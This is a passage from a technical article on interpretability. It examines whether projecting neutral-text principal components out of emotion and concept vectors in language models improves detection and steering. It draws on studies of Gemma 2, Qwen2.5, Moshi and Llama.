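A sensible sweep would use $k$ on the horizontal axis, since a threshold can skip from no components to one or hide a jump of 82. Values such as 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 would do, together with whatever $k$ the 50% threshold selects. Several curves belong on the plot:

- the share of neutral variance deleted and the removed fraction $f_k$;
- detection of the concept on new texts from the original source, on texts from a different source, and on texts that break the link with a suspected confound;
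- the change in score when only the confound changes, for example when someone rewrites a calm scene as dialogue;
- the effect of steering on the intended behaviour and on general fluency;
- the same measures after deleting $k$ random axes, to show what any deletion of that size would do.

If detection falls on the original source but rises on the balanced texts, the deleted components probably held a confound. If it falls on both, they probably held part of the concept.

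The held-out texts should differ from the training texts in more than wording. The recipe of Sofroniew and colleagues produces 12 stories for each pairing of emotion and topic, so a random split would put very similar stories in both sets. Holding out whole topics avoids this. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* similarly never puts the same speaker in both the training and test data for its classifier, and it refits the projection for every split. The final results should also be measured on texts that weren't used to choose $k$, because the best of eight values will look a little better on the texts used to choose it than on new ones.

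With many concepts, the average can hide a few that get much worse. Choosing a separate $k$ for each concept would solve this, but it would also change the angles between the directions for reasons that have nothing to do with the concepts. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* has a scoring rule that would suit a single shared $k$, although the study uses it to choose a layer. It measures AUROC for seven emotions on Reddit comments and on a separate set of dialogues, and computes

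$$S = 0.7\,\min(A_1, A_2) + 0.3\,\min(Q_1, Q_2)$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the averages over the emotions in the two datasets and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the 25th percentiles. Taking the lower value means that a confound found in only one dataset can't raise the score much, and the percentiles penalise a setting that sacrifices the weaker emotions.

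## How much of a direction is removed, and how much of that is signal?

Hollowell's projection removed 18% of the squared length of the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B. To judge whether 18% is a lot, we can compare it with what a random direction would lose. Let $g$ be a vector whose $d$ entries are independent, each with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Its expected squared length is $d\sigma^2$, and the expected squared length of its removed part is

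$$\mathbb{E}\,\|UU^\top g\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(UU^\top\, \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]\big) = \sigma^2 \operatorname{tr}(UU^\top) = k\sigma^2$$

since the trace of a projection is the number of axes it projects onto. A random direction therefore loses $k/d$ of its squared length on average. *DeepInvert* (2026), a paper on recovering text from deliberately obscured embeddings, proves the same result.

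At Hollowell's threshold, the projection removed at most 250 of 4,608 dimensions, so a random direction would lose at most 5.4%, give or take about half a percentage point. The emotion vectors lost more than three times as much, so their overlap with the neutral components isn't due to chance.

Random directions are a low bar, though, because directions computed from real activations tend to lie along high-variance axes. Suppose we take two random batches of neutral texts and subtract one average from the other. The result stands for no concept at all, but its expected squared length along each component is proportional to $\lambda_i$, so the share that the projection removes is about

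$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

A direction made of pure sampling noise from neutral text would lose about half of its squared length, which is the variance threshold. It would lose somewhat less if the texts were new, because components fit the sample they came from best. The emotion vectors lose 18%, which is between the two baselines, so most of their squared length lies outside the main axes of the neutral dialogues.

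Neither baseline shows whether the overlap is confound or concept. *DeepInvert* uses the same two quantities to justify the opposite step, keeping the top components as signal and discarding the rest. When projected onto the top components, noise spread evenly over all dimensions keeps only $k/d$ of its squared length, while the embeddings keep the share of their variance that those components explain.

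The fraction of the signal lost can also be larger than the removed fraction. Suppose a raw direction has a squared length of 100, with 20 from the concept and 80 from confounds at right angles to it. If the projection removes 18, all of it from the concept, the removed fraction is 18% but 90% of the signal is gone.

### Testing the removed part

The removed part is the raw direction minus the cleaned one, so anyone who has both can compute it. Hollowell's *Gemma Emotion Vectors* released both versions of all 171 vectors at all 46 layers. One can test whether the removed part carries signal by scoring held-out texts with it alone. If the part removed from a fear direction separates frightened texts from calm ones, the projection deleted something that helps to detect fear, at least in texts of that kind.

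In the earlier example with class differences of (3, 1) and variances of (4, 1), the removed part alone has a separation $d'$ of 1.5, better than the cleaned direction's 1.0. In the earlier example with fear and topics, where the differences are (1, 1) and the variances (100, 1), the removed part reaches only 0.1.

A poor result from the removed part doesn't prove that it contains no signal, because it lies along the noisiest axes and these can bury a real effect. It is more informative to ask whether the removed part adds anything to the cleaned direction. If the two scores are uncorrelated within each class, the best weighted sum of them has a separation of

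$$d'_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{d_r'^2 + d_c'^2}$$

where $d'_r$ and $d'_c$ are the separations for the removed part and the cleaned direction. This gives 1.80 in the first example, so deletion wasted a lot of usable signal. In the second it gives 1.005, so the cleaned direction has almost everything.

Another check is how the removed part scores the emotion's own word and related words in the vocabulary readout. A token's score under the raw direction is the sum of its scores under the removed part and the cleaned direction. If the removed part of "afraid" ranked "fear" and "panic" near the top of the vocabulary, that would suggest the projection removed signal. Line breaks and commas near the top would make formatting more likely.

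Both of these checks can mistake a confound for signal. If frightened stories contain more dialogue, the removed part may separate them from calm stories only because it detects dialogue. Text pairs can distinguish the two cases. Take pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, let $\delta$ be the average difference between their activations, and compute the share of the raw response that survives the cleaning:

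$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot c}{\delta \cdot v}$$

We can then repeat the measurement with pairs that differ only in the suspected confound. Ideally $\rho$ is close to 1 for the concept pairs and close to 0 for the confound pairs. In the original toy model, cleaning turned the fear direction (3, 2) into (0, 2). If making a scene more frightening changes its activation by (0, 1), the raw and cleaned scores both rise by 2, so $\rho$ is 1. If the first number tracks how much is at stake, a more frightening scene might change the activation by (1, 1). The raw score then rises by 5 and the cleaned score by 2, so $\rho$ is 0.4 and the cleaning has removed 60% of the response.

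$\rho$ measures only the loss of signal, so cleaning could still improve detection in the second case if the first number is noisy enough. Writing the pairs is the hard part. The Tylenol prompts, in which one digit changes the dose from safe to dangerous, are close to ideal for fear. It is harder to change the amount of dialogue in a frightening scene without changing how frightening it is.

### Random deletions and a second corpus

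Even a clear benefit from cleaning might have little to do with the particular axes deleted. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) makes this argument about projections that use labels, because keeping only a few dimensions can improve cosine comparisons whichever dimensions they are. The paper therefore compares its labelled axes with an equal number of principal components. The principal components did not improve the comparisons or made them worse, so the labelled axes must have done more than reduce the number of dimensions. The paper adds that earlier work on concept erasure did not include this control.

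Neutral projection deletes principal components, so the control should delete random axes. Deleting the same number of random axes is easy, but it isn't a very demanding control, because in Hollowell's setting it removes at most about 5% of an emotion vector, which would hardly change anything.

A stricter control removes as much of the direction as neutral projection does. For a single direction, let $\hat v$ be $v$ rescaled to length one and $z$ a random vector of length one perpendicular to it. Deleting the axis

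$$u = \sqrt{f}\,\hat v + \sqrt{1-f}\;z$$

removes exactly a fraction $f$ of the squared length, so the result has the same cosine with the raw direction as the properly cleaned one. The only difference is where the removed part points.

To study how 171 emotions relate to each other, we need a deletion that applies to all of them. Since the raw vectors add up to zero, they span at most 170 dimensions. Deleting 31 random axes from within that span removes 31/170 of their total squared length on average, or about 18%. We could repeat this a thousand times and see how often a random deletion improves the agreement with human ratings as much as deleting the neutral components does. We could do this with the released vectors, without running the model again.

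Repeating the cleaning with a second neutral corpus shows how much the removed part depends on an arbitrary choice of texts. If dialogues and stories lead to nearly the same removed part, that part reflects something common to both. It could still be pleasantness, which may vary a little in both. If the removed parts differ, the text pairs can be used to check for lost signal, starting with the pieces that only one corpus removes.

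In the follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell redrew the neutral dialogues and repeated the cleaning 500 times. In both 27B models, the median emotion's own word first entered the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens at layer 23 in every redraw, so the result doesn't depend on which dialogues were in the sample. However, all the redraws came from the same 500 dialogues, so the result could differ with neutral stories or code.

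### Raw and cleaned vectors in Gemma 2

The best published evidence on what cleaning changes comes from Hollowell's main study, which used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, not yet trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 205,200 stories and the 500 neutral dialogues. Most results are from layer 31 of 46, about two thirds of the way through the model, where Sofroniew and colleagues also measured.

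Hollowell reports that the projection removes 18% of the raw variance and gives a Frobenius-norm ratio of 0.43. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so it measures the combined length of the 171 vectors. The raw vectors average to zero, so variance and squared length are interchangeable here. The two figures therefore agree if 0.43 is the combined length of the removed parts divided by that of the raw vectors, because 0.43 squared is 0.185. In that case, the combined length of the cleaned vectors is about 0.90 times that of the raw ones. If 0.43 instead compared the cleaned vectors with the raw ones, the projection would have removed about 82% of the variance.

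As in the study of six models, Hollowell correlated the first principal component of the emotion vectors with human ratings of pleasantness (valence) and the second with ratings of arousal. The ratings cover 45 of the emotions and come from a 1977 study by James Russell and Albert Mehrabian. The last two rows below are for the vectors built from the embedding table.

| Vectors and rating | Raw | Cleaned | Change |
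| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 31, pleasantness | 0.681 | 0.720 | +0.039 |
| Layer 31, arousal | 0.619 | 0.668 | +0.049 |
| Embedding table, pleasantness | 0.378 | 0.479 | +0.101 |
| Embedding table, arousal | 0.282 | 0.179 | −0.103 |

These changes are small compared with the uncertainty from having only 45 rated emotions. Hollowell resampled the emotions 10,000 times and found 95% intervals of 0.54 to 0.85 for pleasantness at layer 31 and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Both raw values lie well inside these intervals. For the embedding table, a standard approximation gives intervals of roughly 0.22 to 0.68 for pleasantness and −0.12 to 0.45 for arousal, which also contain the raw values.

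But these intervals overstate the uncertainty about cleaning's effect. They show how much a single correlation would vary across samples of emotions, but a sample that raises the correlation for the cleaned vectors will usually raise it for the raw vectors too. A paired bootstrap would recompute both correlations on each resample and record the difference. In the follow-up, Hollowell used this approach to compare models of different sizes, and the standard errors were 22% to 27% as large as those from the formula for independent correlations.

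If we assume the same reduction for raw and cleaned vectors, the gains at layer 31 are each about 1.5 standard errors. The changes for the embedding table are a little over 2 standard errors for pleasantness and about 2 for arousal, in opposite directions. These figures are rough, because raw and cleaned vectors from one model should resemble each other more than vectors from two models do, so the true errors may be smaller still.

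We can rule out the sampling of stories as the cause of the gains at layer 31. When Hollowell redrew the stories for this model and kept the neutral components fixed, the standard deviation was only 0.003 for the correlation with pleasantness and 0.010 for the correlation with arousal. The cleaning slightly raised both correlations on these stories and these 45 emotions, but we don't know whether it would do so for other emotions.

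The other comparisons between raw and cleaned vectors also mostly found small differences. More pleasant emotions tended to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.37 for the raw vectors and 0.41 for the cleaned ones. The follow-up found that the main axis explains less of the variation among emotions in larger models. From the 2B to the 27B model, its share fell by 4.9 percentage points in the base models and 4.6 in the instruction-tuned ones with cleaned vectors, compared with 4.8 and 5.5 points with raw vectors.

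The readout is an exception. With cleaning, the median emotion's own word was already in the top 10,000 tokens at the first layer in all four smaller models. Without it, this was no longer true of the instruction-tuned 2B model. The story prompt banned the emotion words, so their appearance in the readout is reasonably good evidence that a direction points to the right concept. In that instruction-tuned model, the projection probably removed something that obscured the emotion in the raw vectors.

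The 9B model's scores may have a similar problem. Hollowell scored the 500 neutral dialogues with the same raw vectors in the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model. With each model's mean activation subtracted, the average scores for the 171 emotions correlated between the two versions at 0.83 for 2B, 0.95 for 27B, and −0.12 for 9B. A few high-variance dimensions accounted for the 9B disagreement. Neutral projection might well remove them, since it computes its components from the same dialogues, but the comparison doesn't include cleaned vectors.

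### Human ratings as a test of lost signal

Cleaning could have removed some pleasantness along with a larger amount of unrelated variation, and agreement with human ratings would still rise. The fall in arousal for the embedding table may not be a loss of signal, because Hollowell's measure uses only the second component, and deleting axes can change which component an attribute falls on.

Arousal is especially prone to this. At layer 31, the second component of the cleaned vectors correlates with arousal at 0.67, the second and third together at 0.75, and a fit of several components to the arousal ratings at 0.89. A better comparison would train such a fit on some of the emotions and predict the ratings of the rest, separately for the raw vectors, the cleaned vectors and the removed parts.

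Agreement on arousal also depends heavily on choices unrelated to cleaning. Hollowell tried a newer set of ratings and, separately, recomputed the main axes from random subsets of 27 emotions. The follow-up measured the smallest base model one layer later.

| Change to the analysis | Correlation with arousal |
| --- | --- |
| Cleaning the vectors, 27B | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| Using the newer ratings, 27B | 0.67 to 0.50 |
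| Using 27 random emotions, 27B | 0.67 to 0.43 (median) |
| Measuring one layer later, 2B | 0.50 to 0.66 |

Each of the other three changes has at least three times the effect of the cleaning. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found that the story corpus matters too. A study that tuned its cleaning to maximise this correlation could easily be fitting to one of these choices.

Even a perfect measurement of pleasantness and arousal would capture only part of the variation among the emotion vectors. In Gemma 2 27B, the two components together explain 40% of the variation among the cleaned vectors. The other 60% includes whatever distinguishes emotions similar in both respects, perhaps guilt from shame or envy from resentment. The projection could blur those distinctions without affecting the results of the ratings test.

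Some confounds would also improve the agreement with human ratings. The vectors from the embedding table reflect only vocabulary, but they still correlate with pleasantness at 0.48 after cleaning. Hollowell also split the 100 story topics into two halves and matched emotions between them using only word counts. About 88% of the emotions were closest to their own counterpart, and leaving out the emotion names made no difference. Word choice is therefore enough to tell most of these emotions apart. A direction that mainly tracked the vocabulary of happy stories could agree well with human ratings, and projecting out this confound might lower the agreement.

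The ratings are a questionable standard. They record what 300 people thought of 151 English words about half a century ago, and psychologists still dispute whether two dimensions are enough to describe emotions. A language model could also represent emotions differently from how people rate them. If so, moving the vectors closer to the ratings would make them less accurate descriptions of the model.

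Concepts with known logical relations avoid some of these problems because they allow a test whose correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's ratings. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) builds vectors for 136 mathematical concepts in several ways. A text about a special kind of structure should score higher on the general structure it belongs to than on an unrelated one. It barely did when the vectors were built by subtracting only a single baseline corpus, because a large component common to all the concepts made the vectors nearly parallel. Deleting the top 10 principal components of the pooled texts helped, but the vectors remained aligned. This isn't quite neutral projection, since those texts were about the concepts themselves, but the same test would be easy to apply to neutral projection.

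### Finding the right emotion in the legal simulation

*Reading Between The Lines* uses a more direct test than human ratings, but it doesn't compare the cleaned directions with the raw ones. It tracks the moods of simulated witnesses in depositions, where lawyers question a witness under oath before a trial. For this, it built directions for 23 emotions at layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 125 stories per emotion spread over 25 topics. It tested the cleaned directions on 40 held-out stories per emotion, ranking all 23 emotions by score for each of the 920 stories.

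*Reading Between The Lines* reports that the mean rank of the correct emotion "improved from the 12/23 chance expectation to 3.9/23 after denoising". The 12 is the rank expected by chance, not the rank before denoising, though the wording suggests a before-and-after comparison. The raw directions might have reached 3.9 as well, or done better or worse.

A mean rank of 3.9 implies that on average 2.9 of the 22 wrong emotions scored higher than the correct one, so the correct emotion scored higher in about 87% of these comparisons. The projection therefore left enough to tell the emotions apart fairly well. This is decent evidence that the cleaned directions contain emotion, or at least something that goes with it in stories.

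Ranking the same 920 stories with the raw directions would show whether the cleaning helped, but a fair comparison has to account for the large mean $\mu$ that all activations share. This mean adds a constant $\mu \cdot v_e$ to every story's score for emotion $e$. The constant doesn't affect how stories rank on one emotion, but it can move that emotion up or down in every story's ranking of emotions. Neutral projection may change these constants, and therefore the emotion rankings, even if it removes no confound.

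Hollowell found such offsets when testing the Gemma vectors on twelve emotional scenarios. The intended emotion didn't score highest in any of them. After Hollowell subtracted each emotion's average score over the scenarios, the intended emotion was among the top 15 of 171 in all twelve. Hollowell doesn't count this as a finding, because the adjustment came after the stricter test had failed, but it does show that a simple subtraction can change ranks a lot. A comparison of raw and cleaned directions should therefore subtract these averages from both sets of scores. Otherwise, a correction that needs no neutral components could be attributed to the projection.

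The same caution applies to any study that reports only cleaned results. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* reports both cleaned and uncleaned results because the projection may remove information relevant to sentiment.

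## Does a cleaned direction detect and steer better?

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compares raw and cleaned directions most fully, because it runs both through the same tests. It covers eight emotions (joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust) in two small Qwen2.5 models, where cleaning removes a single dominant axis. Cleaning made a large difference when one fixed direction was used alone to detect or steer, but little difference when a classifier or an intervention could use all eight directions together.

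### Detection with one score or eight

The cleaned directions were much better at detecting individual emotions, and the average AUROC rose from just over 0.6 to almost 0.9 in both models. This improvement is good evidence that cleaning removed noise, but weaker evidence that only emotion is left, because the 879 held-out test comments come from the same dataset as the directions.

The advantage disappeared when classifiers predicted sentiment from all eight scores, both on tweets and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. On SST-2, the smaller model's raw scores gave an accuracy of 81.88% and its cleaned scores 81.77%, a difference of one sentence out of 872. On tweets, the smaller model's raw emotion scores gave 89%, compared with 53% for seven random directions, so the raw scores held a lot of information about sentiment.

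The likely reason, as suggested earlier, is that a classifier can subtract noise that the scores share. A toy model shows how this works even when each score looks useless. Suppose activations have two numbers. The first is +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second, $t$, has nothing to do with sentiment and a standard deviation of 10. Let the joy direction be (1, 2) and the gratitude direction (1, 1). With $s$ for the first number, the scores are

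$$\text{joy} = s + 2t, \qquad \text{gratitude} = s + t$$

The joy and gratitude scores are each nearly useless alone, with separations $d'$ of 0.10 and 0.20. But twice the gratitude score minus the joy score is exactly $s$, which has a separation of 2. A classifier can learn these weights from labelled examples, while someone who reads only the joy score has to delete the second axis first.

This account of the Qwen results is an inference, though it fits the pattern well. We could test it by combining the eight directions using the classifier's learned weights. If the account is right, the combined direction should be nearly perpendicular to the top neutral component, even though the raw directions are not. The study's public release includes its code but not its directions or trained classifiers, so the test would require recomputing them.

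The study's geometric results point the same way. Cleaning brought its valence direction, the average of the positive emotion directions minus that of the negative ones, much closer to the sentiment direction for tweets. The study also measures coverage, the share of the sentiment direction's squared length that lies in the space spanned by all eight emotion directions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\|QQ^\top d\|^2}{\|d\|^2}$$

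Here $d$ is the sentiment direction and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular axes for the emotion space. For tweets, the raw space covered 59% of the sentiment direction in the smaller model and 57% in the larger, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size.

The best direction inside a space has a cosine with $d$ equal to the square root of the coverage. The raw emotion space therefore contained a direction with a cosine of 0.77 in the smaller model and 0.76 in the larger one. Averaging the raw directions with fixed weights missed these directions almost completely, because the dominant axis mostly determined the result. After cleaning, averaging with the same weights came close to them.

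The study also gave classifiers the model's own sentiment prediction along with the eight emotion scores, and tested some of them on Amazon reviews without retraining. Raw scores were slightly more accurate than cleaned ones in seven of eight comparisons (two models in four settings), and no difference was larger than 0.30 percentage points. These results show little sign of the better transfer one might expect from cleaned scores, which contain less of whatever is peculiar to the training texts.

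### Steering towards positive or negative

To test steering, the study had the models label texts as positive or negative and changed the activations of the text's tokens at one layer. It added a vector 1%, 2.5% or 5% as long as the token's own activation, then subtracted the same vector in a separate run. The outcome was the margin, the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", and the response is half the difference in margin between the two runs. Every direction entered at the same length, as did 50 random directions for comparison. The responses at 5% were:

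| Model and texts | Raw valence | Cleaned valence | Sentiment direction | Strongest random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.101 | 0.799 | 1.185 | 0.219 |
| 3B, film reviews | 0.342 | 1.208 | 2.326 | 0.473 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.398 | 0.187 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.276 | 1.214 | 1.305 | 0.590 |

Adding the cleaned direction multiplies the odds of "positive" over "negative" by about 3.4 (a response of 1.214), compared with only 1.3 for the raw direction (a response of 0.276). On tweets, the cleaned valence direction steered almost as strongly as the sentiment direction, which requires sentiment labels to compute.

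Cleaned valence beat the strongest random direction at all three strengths, and raw valence never did. But the three strengths add little independent evidence, because the responses are almost exactly proportional to strength. In the smaller model on film reviews, the responses to cleaned valence were 0.160, 0.400 and 0.799. The result therefore rests on four comparisons (two models on two datasets), but all four agree and the differences are large.

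The steering comparison slightly favours the cleaned directions, because the study chose one layer per model based on how well the cleaned directions detected emotions there. Raw valence might have steered better at another layer. The AUROC averages don't have this problem, since they include every layer.

### Why detection and steering differ

A high-variance axis harms detection by adding noise to the score. It doesn't add this noise in steering, because the researcher adds the same vector whatever the text. The axis can still harm steering if the vector has a fixed length, because the component along the axis leaves less of that length for the other components.

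To see this, let $\hat v$, $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ be the raw direction, the removed part and the cleaned direction, all rescaled to length one. With a removed fraction $f$,

$$\hat v = \sqrt{f}\,\hat r + \sqrt{1-f}\,\hat c$$

For small pushes, the output responds in proportion to the vector we add. The responses $R$ to pushes of equal length then obey the same equation:

$$R_{\text{raw}} = \sqrt{f}\,R_{\text{removed}} + \sqrt{1-f}\,R_{\text{cleaned}}$$

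If the removed part has no effect on the output, cleaning multiplies the response by $1/\sqrt{1-f}$. If the removed part does push the output towards the concept, cleaning helps only when

$$\frac{R_{\text{removed}}}{R_{\text{cleaned}}} < \frac{1-\sqrt{1-f}}{\sqrt f}$$

The right-hand side is 0.22 when the projection removes 18%, 0.41 when it removes 50% and 0.72 when it removes 90%. At 18%, then, cleaning strengthens steering only if the removed part is less than about a fifth as effective as the kept part at the same length. The condition for better detection compares variances instead, so cleaning can easily improve detection without strengthening steering, or the reverse.

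The earlier example with fear and topics shows that cleaning can improve detection while weakening steering. Fear raises both numbers by 1, and topic gives the first number a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. Deleting the first number raises the separation from 0.20 to 1.00, regardless of how the model's later layers use the two numbers. The effect on steering does depend on those layers. Suppose we steer with vectors of length one. If the later layers use only the second number to set how frightened a reply sounds, the raw direction (0.71, 0.71) has an effect of 0.71 and the cleaned direction (0, 1) has an effect of 1. If they add the two numbers together, the raw direction has an effect of 1.41 and cleaning reduces it to 1.

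The Qwen results suggest that the deleted axis mostly added length to the valence direction and had little effect on the sentiment prediction. If the axis had no effect, the ratio of the raw response to the cleaned response would be $\sqrt{1-f}$ on any texts, where $f$ is the fraction of the direction's squared length that the projection removes. In the larger model, the ratio was 0.28 on film reviews and 0.23 on tweets. These values are fairly close and would mean that the projection removed 92% to 95% of the squared length. In the smaller model, the ratios were 0.13 on film reviews and 0.28 on tweets. This difference is too large for an axis with no effect, so the axis probably changed the sentiment prediction on at least one of the datasets.

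The possible gain may be much smaller in other models. Hollowell found that cleaning removed 18% of the vectors' squared length overall in Gemma 2 27B. If the removed part had no effect on the output, deleting it would strengthen steering by only about 10%. The gain would be larger only if the removed part pushed the output away from the concept.

Even this gain depends on what counts as an equal push. Researchers usually fix the length of the push because large changes can make a model incoherent. But a push of length 5 is half a standard deviation along an axis with a variance of 100, and five standard deviations along one with a variance of 1. At equal length, a cleaned direction may therefore push activations much further outside their normal range. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* measured only the probabilities of two labels, so its results would not show a loss of fluency.

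The alternative is to make each push one standard deviation of the activations along its direction. In the example with fear and topics, that is 7.1 for the raw direction and 1 for the cleaned one. The raw push moves the second number by 5, and the cleaned push moves it by 1. If the later layers use only the second number, cleaning strengthens steering by 41% when both pushes have the same length, but weakens it by 80% when each push is one standard deviation.

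### Removing the emotion directions from the model

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* also ran the opposite intervention, ablation. It removed from every text token's activation the component in the space spanned by the eight emotion directions. This space has seven dimensions because the eight directions add up to zero.

On 600 tweets, removing the raw space lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 87.17% to 77.83%, and removing the cleaned space lowered it to 78.50%. The larger model's accuracy fell from 87.50% to 77.83% without the raw space and to 80.50% without the cleaned space. Removing seven random dimensions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in either model.

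This contrast exaggerates how special the emotion directions are. Activations have large values along some axes and small values along most, so a random space contains very little of an activation. In these models, removing an emotion space took away between 3.9% and 8.1% of the tokens' squared length, while removing a random space took away less than 0.8%.

The study therefore repeated the test with changes of equal size. For each text, it removed only enough of the emotion component to match the size of the random removal, roughly 20% to 40% of that component. Removing raw emotion directions then lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger. With cleaned directions, the gaps were 2.23 and 1.19 points, so cleaning made practically no difference.

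All four effects on tweets were statistically significant after correcting for eight comparisons, though the two in the larger model were only barely so. None of the four effects on film reviews was significant. The researchers had already analyzed the same 600 tweets, so they treat the results as exploratory. They also point out that the emotion spaces overlap heavily with the sentiment direction, so the losses may not be due to emotion itself.

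The table gives the study's main comparisons of raw and cleaned directions. The AUROC is for Reddit comments and the other results are for tweets.

| Measure | Directions used | 0.5B, raw to cleaned | 3B, raw to cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for an emotion | One | 0.616 to 0.883 | 0.611 to 0.891 |
| Cosine of valence with sentiment | One fixed average | 0.076 to 0.717 | 0.166 to 0.664 |
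| Steering response at 5% | One fixed average | 0.112 to 0.393 | 0.276 to 1.214 |
| Accuracy of sentiment classifier | All eight | 88.66% to 87.99% | 90.70% to 90.09% |
| Coverage of sentiment direction | All eight | 59% to 67% | 57% to 63% |
| Excess loss after matched removal | All eight | 2.39 to 2.23 points | 1.10 to 1.19 points |

Cleaning should therefore matter most to people who read or add one direction at a time, as most studies of emotion vectors do. But both models are small and come from the same family. The study also included no full threshold sweep and tested the deletion of only one axis in each model, so its results don't show what happens when a threshold removes dozens of components, some of which the model may use to produce the concept.

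### Deletions that weaken steering

Three other studies deleted a component from their steering vectors and found that steering often became weaker. They chose the components using emotional speech, successful steering vectors or suspected confounds, not neutral text. They show that deleting a component the model uses can weaken steering, but not how often neutral projection deletes one.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* deleted the component shared by four emotion directions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. An emotion classifier then rated Moshi's speech. Steering with the full "angry" direction gave an average probability of 0.184 for anger and 0.334 for happiness. Deleting half of the shared component raised anger to 0.288 and lowered happiness to 0.162. It also lowered the word error rate from 32.2% to 22.6%. Deleting the whole component reduced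 anger to 0.016.

All of these vectors had the same length, so length can't explain the collapse. The directions for anger, happiness and surprise each had a cosine of 0.89 to 0.94 with the shared component, so fully deleting it removed 79% to 88% of their squared length. Rescaling then made the remainder two to three times as long, including any error in it. The sadness direction lost only about 6%, and its effect hardly changed. For surprise, even deleting half of the shared component made steering worse.

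Moshi also clearly shows that an emotion can be detectable in a model's activations even when steering towards it mostly fails. A classifier trained on the activations distinguished anger, happiness and surprise in new speakers with 68% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. Yet steering towards anger or surprise with the full directions mostly produced speech that sounded happy.

A component can also matter because it reflects what the model is about to do. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared ways to build steering vectors in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The target behaviours included mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing to answer and giving nonsensical answers. A second model judged whether each reply showed the target behaviour and was still readable. Vectors taken from the last token before the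 behaviour began usually worked better than vectors averaged over answers that already showed it.

To find out why averages over answers sometimes worked too, Ye and colleagues took a direction $u$ from the moment before the behaviour and deleted it from these averages. For vectors averaged over both the prompt and the answer, the success rates were:

| Model | Before deletion | After deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
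| Gemma 2 9B | 0.521 | 0.305 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.231 | 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.527 | 0.334 |

Each figure is the best result over a grid of layers and strengths, so a higher strength within that grid couldn't make up for the deletion. The size of the loss isn't surprising, since $u$ was a good steering vector, but it shows that a single axis can account for more than a third of a vector's success.

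The same study also made steering work much better by subtracting activations from matched prompts. Suppose the goal is to make the model mention dogs. One prompt contains an instruction and examples about dogs, then ends with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The matching prompt has the same ending but no instruction or examples. Subtracting the second prompt's activation from the first's removes what their shared text contributes. In Gemma, steering with averages of these differences succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 60% for differences between ordinary contrasting prompts and 29% with no subtraction.

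Projection can delete part of the target's own effect, which subtraction keeps. Suppose the activation is (5, 1) with the target and (4, 0) without it. Subtraction gives (1, 1), while projecting out the first axis gives (0, 1), which loses the target's effect on that axis. Sofroniew and colleagues do both, subtracting the mean over emotions before the neutral projection. The improvement that Ye and colleagues found supports subtraction, but we can't count it as evidence for projection.

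Cleaning may weaken steering by removing a confound that steered well, so weaker steering isn't always a bad sign. The best example is *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), which steered four open models towards taking more or less risk in two games. The player decides how many cards to turn over in one game and how far to pump up a balloon in the other. Some vectors came from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible", and others from the model's own choices in the games.

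The researchers suspected that the instruction vectors partly encoded "give a large number". They built twelve directions for shortcuts like this one, including one from the difference between "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards". They then projected all twelve out of the instruction vectors and out of the vectors from the model's own choices. The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the games, and the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. Projecting out just the two directions for quantities of cards and pumps left the instruction vectors with 43% of their effect. Projecting out a direction that captured only the game's vocabulary did not change their effect.

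Increasing the steering strength did not restore the cleaned instruction vectors' effect on the games. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the strength sixteenfold, and at every strength the average effect stayed within the range they expected from random directions. The same vectors still kept about 60% of their effect on questionnaires about risk-taking.

The fraction of a vector that a deletion removes turned out to be a poor guide to how much the deletion weakens steering. In one comparison, deletion shortened the instruction vectors by 5% but removed 59% of their effect. The deleted part, which is perpendicular to what remains, was about 31% as long as the original vector. If the two parts' effects add and scale with length, the deleted part was over four times as effective as the rest at equal length. Neutral projection may therefore weaken steering substantially even when it removes only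 10% or 18% of a vector.

Steering with a cleaned vector can also still affect the deleted axes, because later layers process the steered activations and can write to those axes. When Kocielnik and colleagues deleted the twelve shortcut directions only from the vectors, steering towards risk kept about 65% of its effect on the questionnaires. When they deleted the same directions from the model's activations at every layer, the effect vanished, while deleting twelve random directions left it intact. Deleting the shortcut directions also shifted the model's answers when there was no steering, so the model may need those directions to turn any internal change into a number on a rating scale.

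In the card game, the direction for turning over many cards moved behaviour by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the direct instruction to take maximum risks. Judging directions only by how strongly they steer would therefore have favoured the card-turning shortcut. This component may not be a confound at all, though, because turning over many cards is how a player takes risks in this game. One could test this by steering with the raw and cleaned vectors while asking a question such as "How many copies should I print?". A vector for risk should barely change the answer, but a vector for large numbers should raise it.

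## How do nullspace projection and concept erasure differ?

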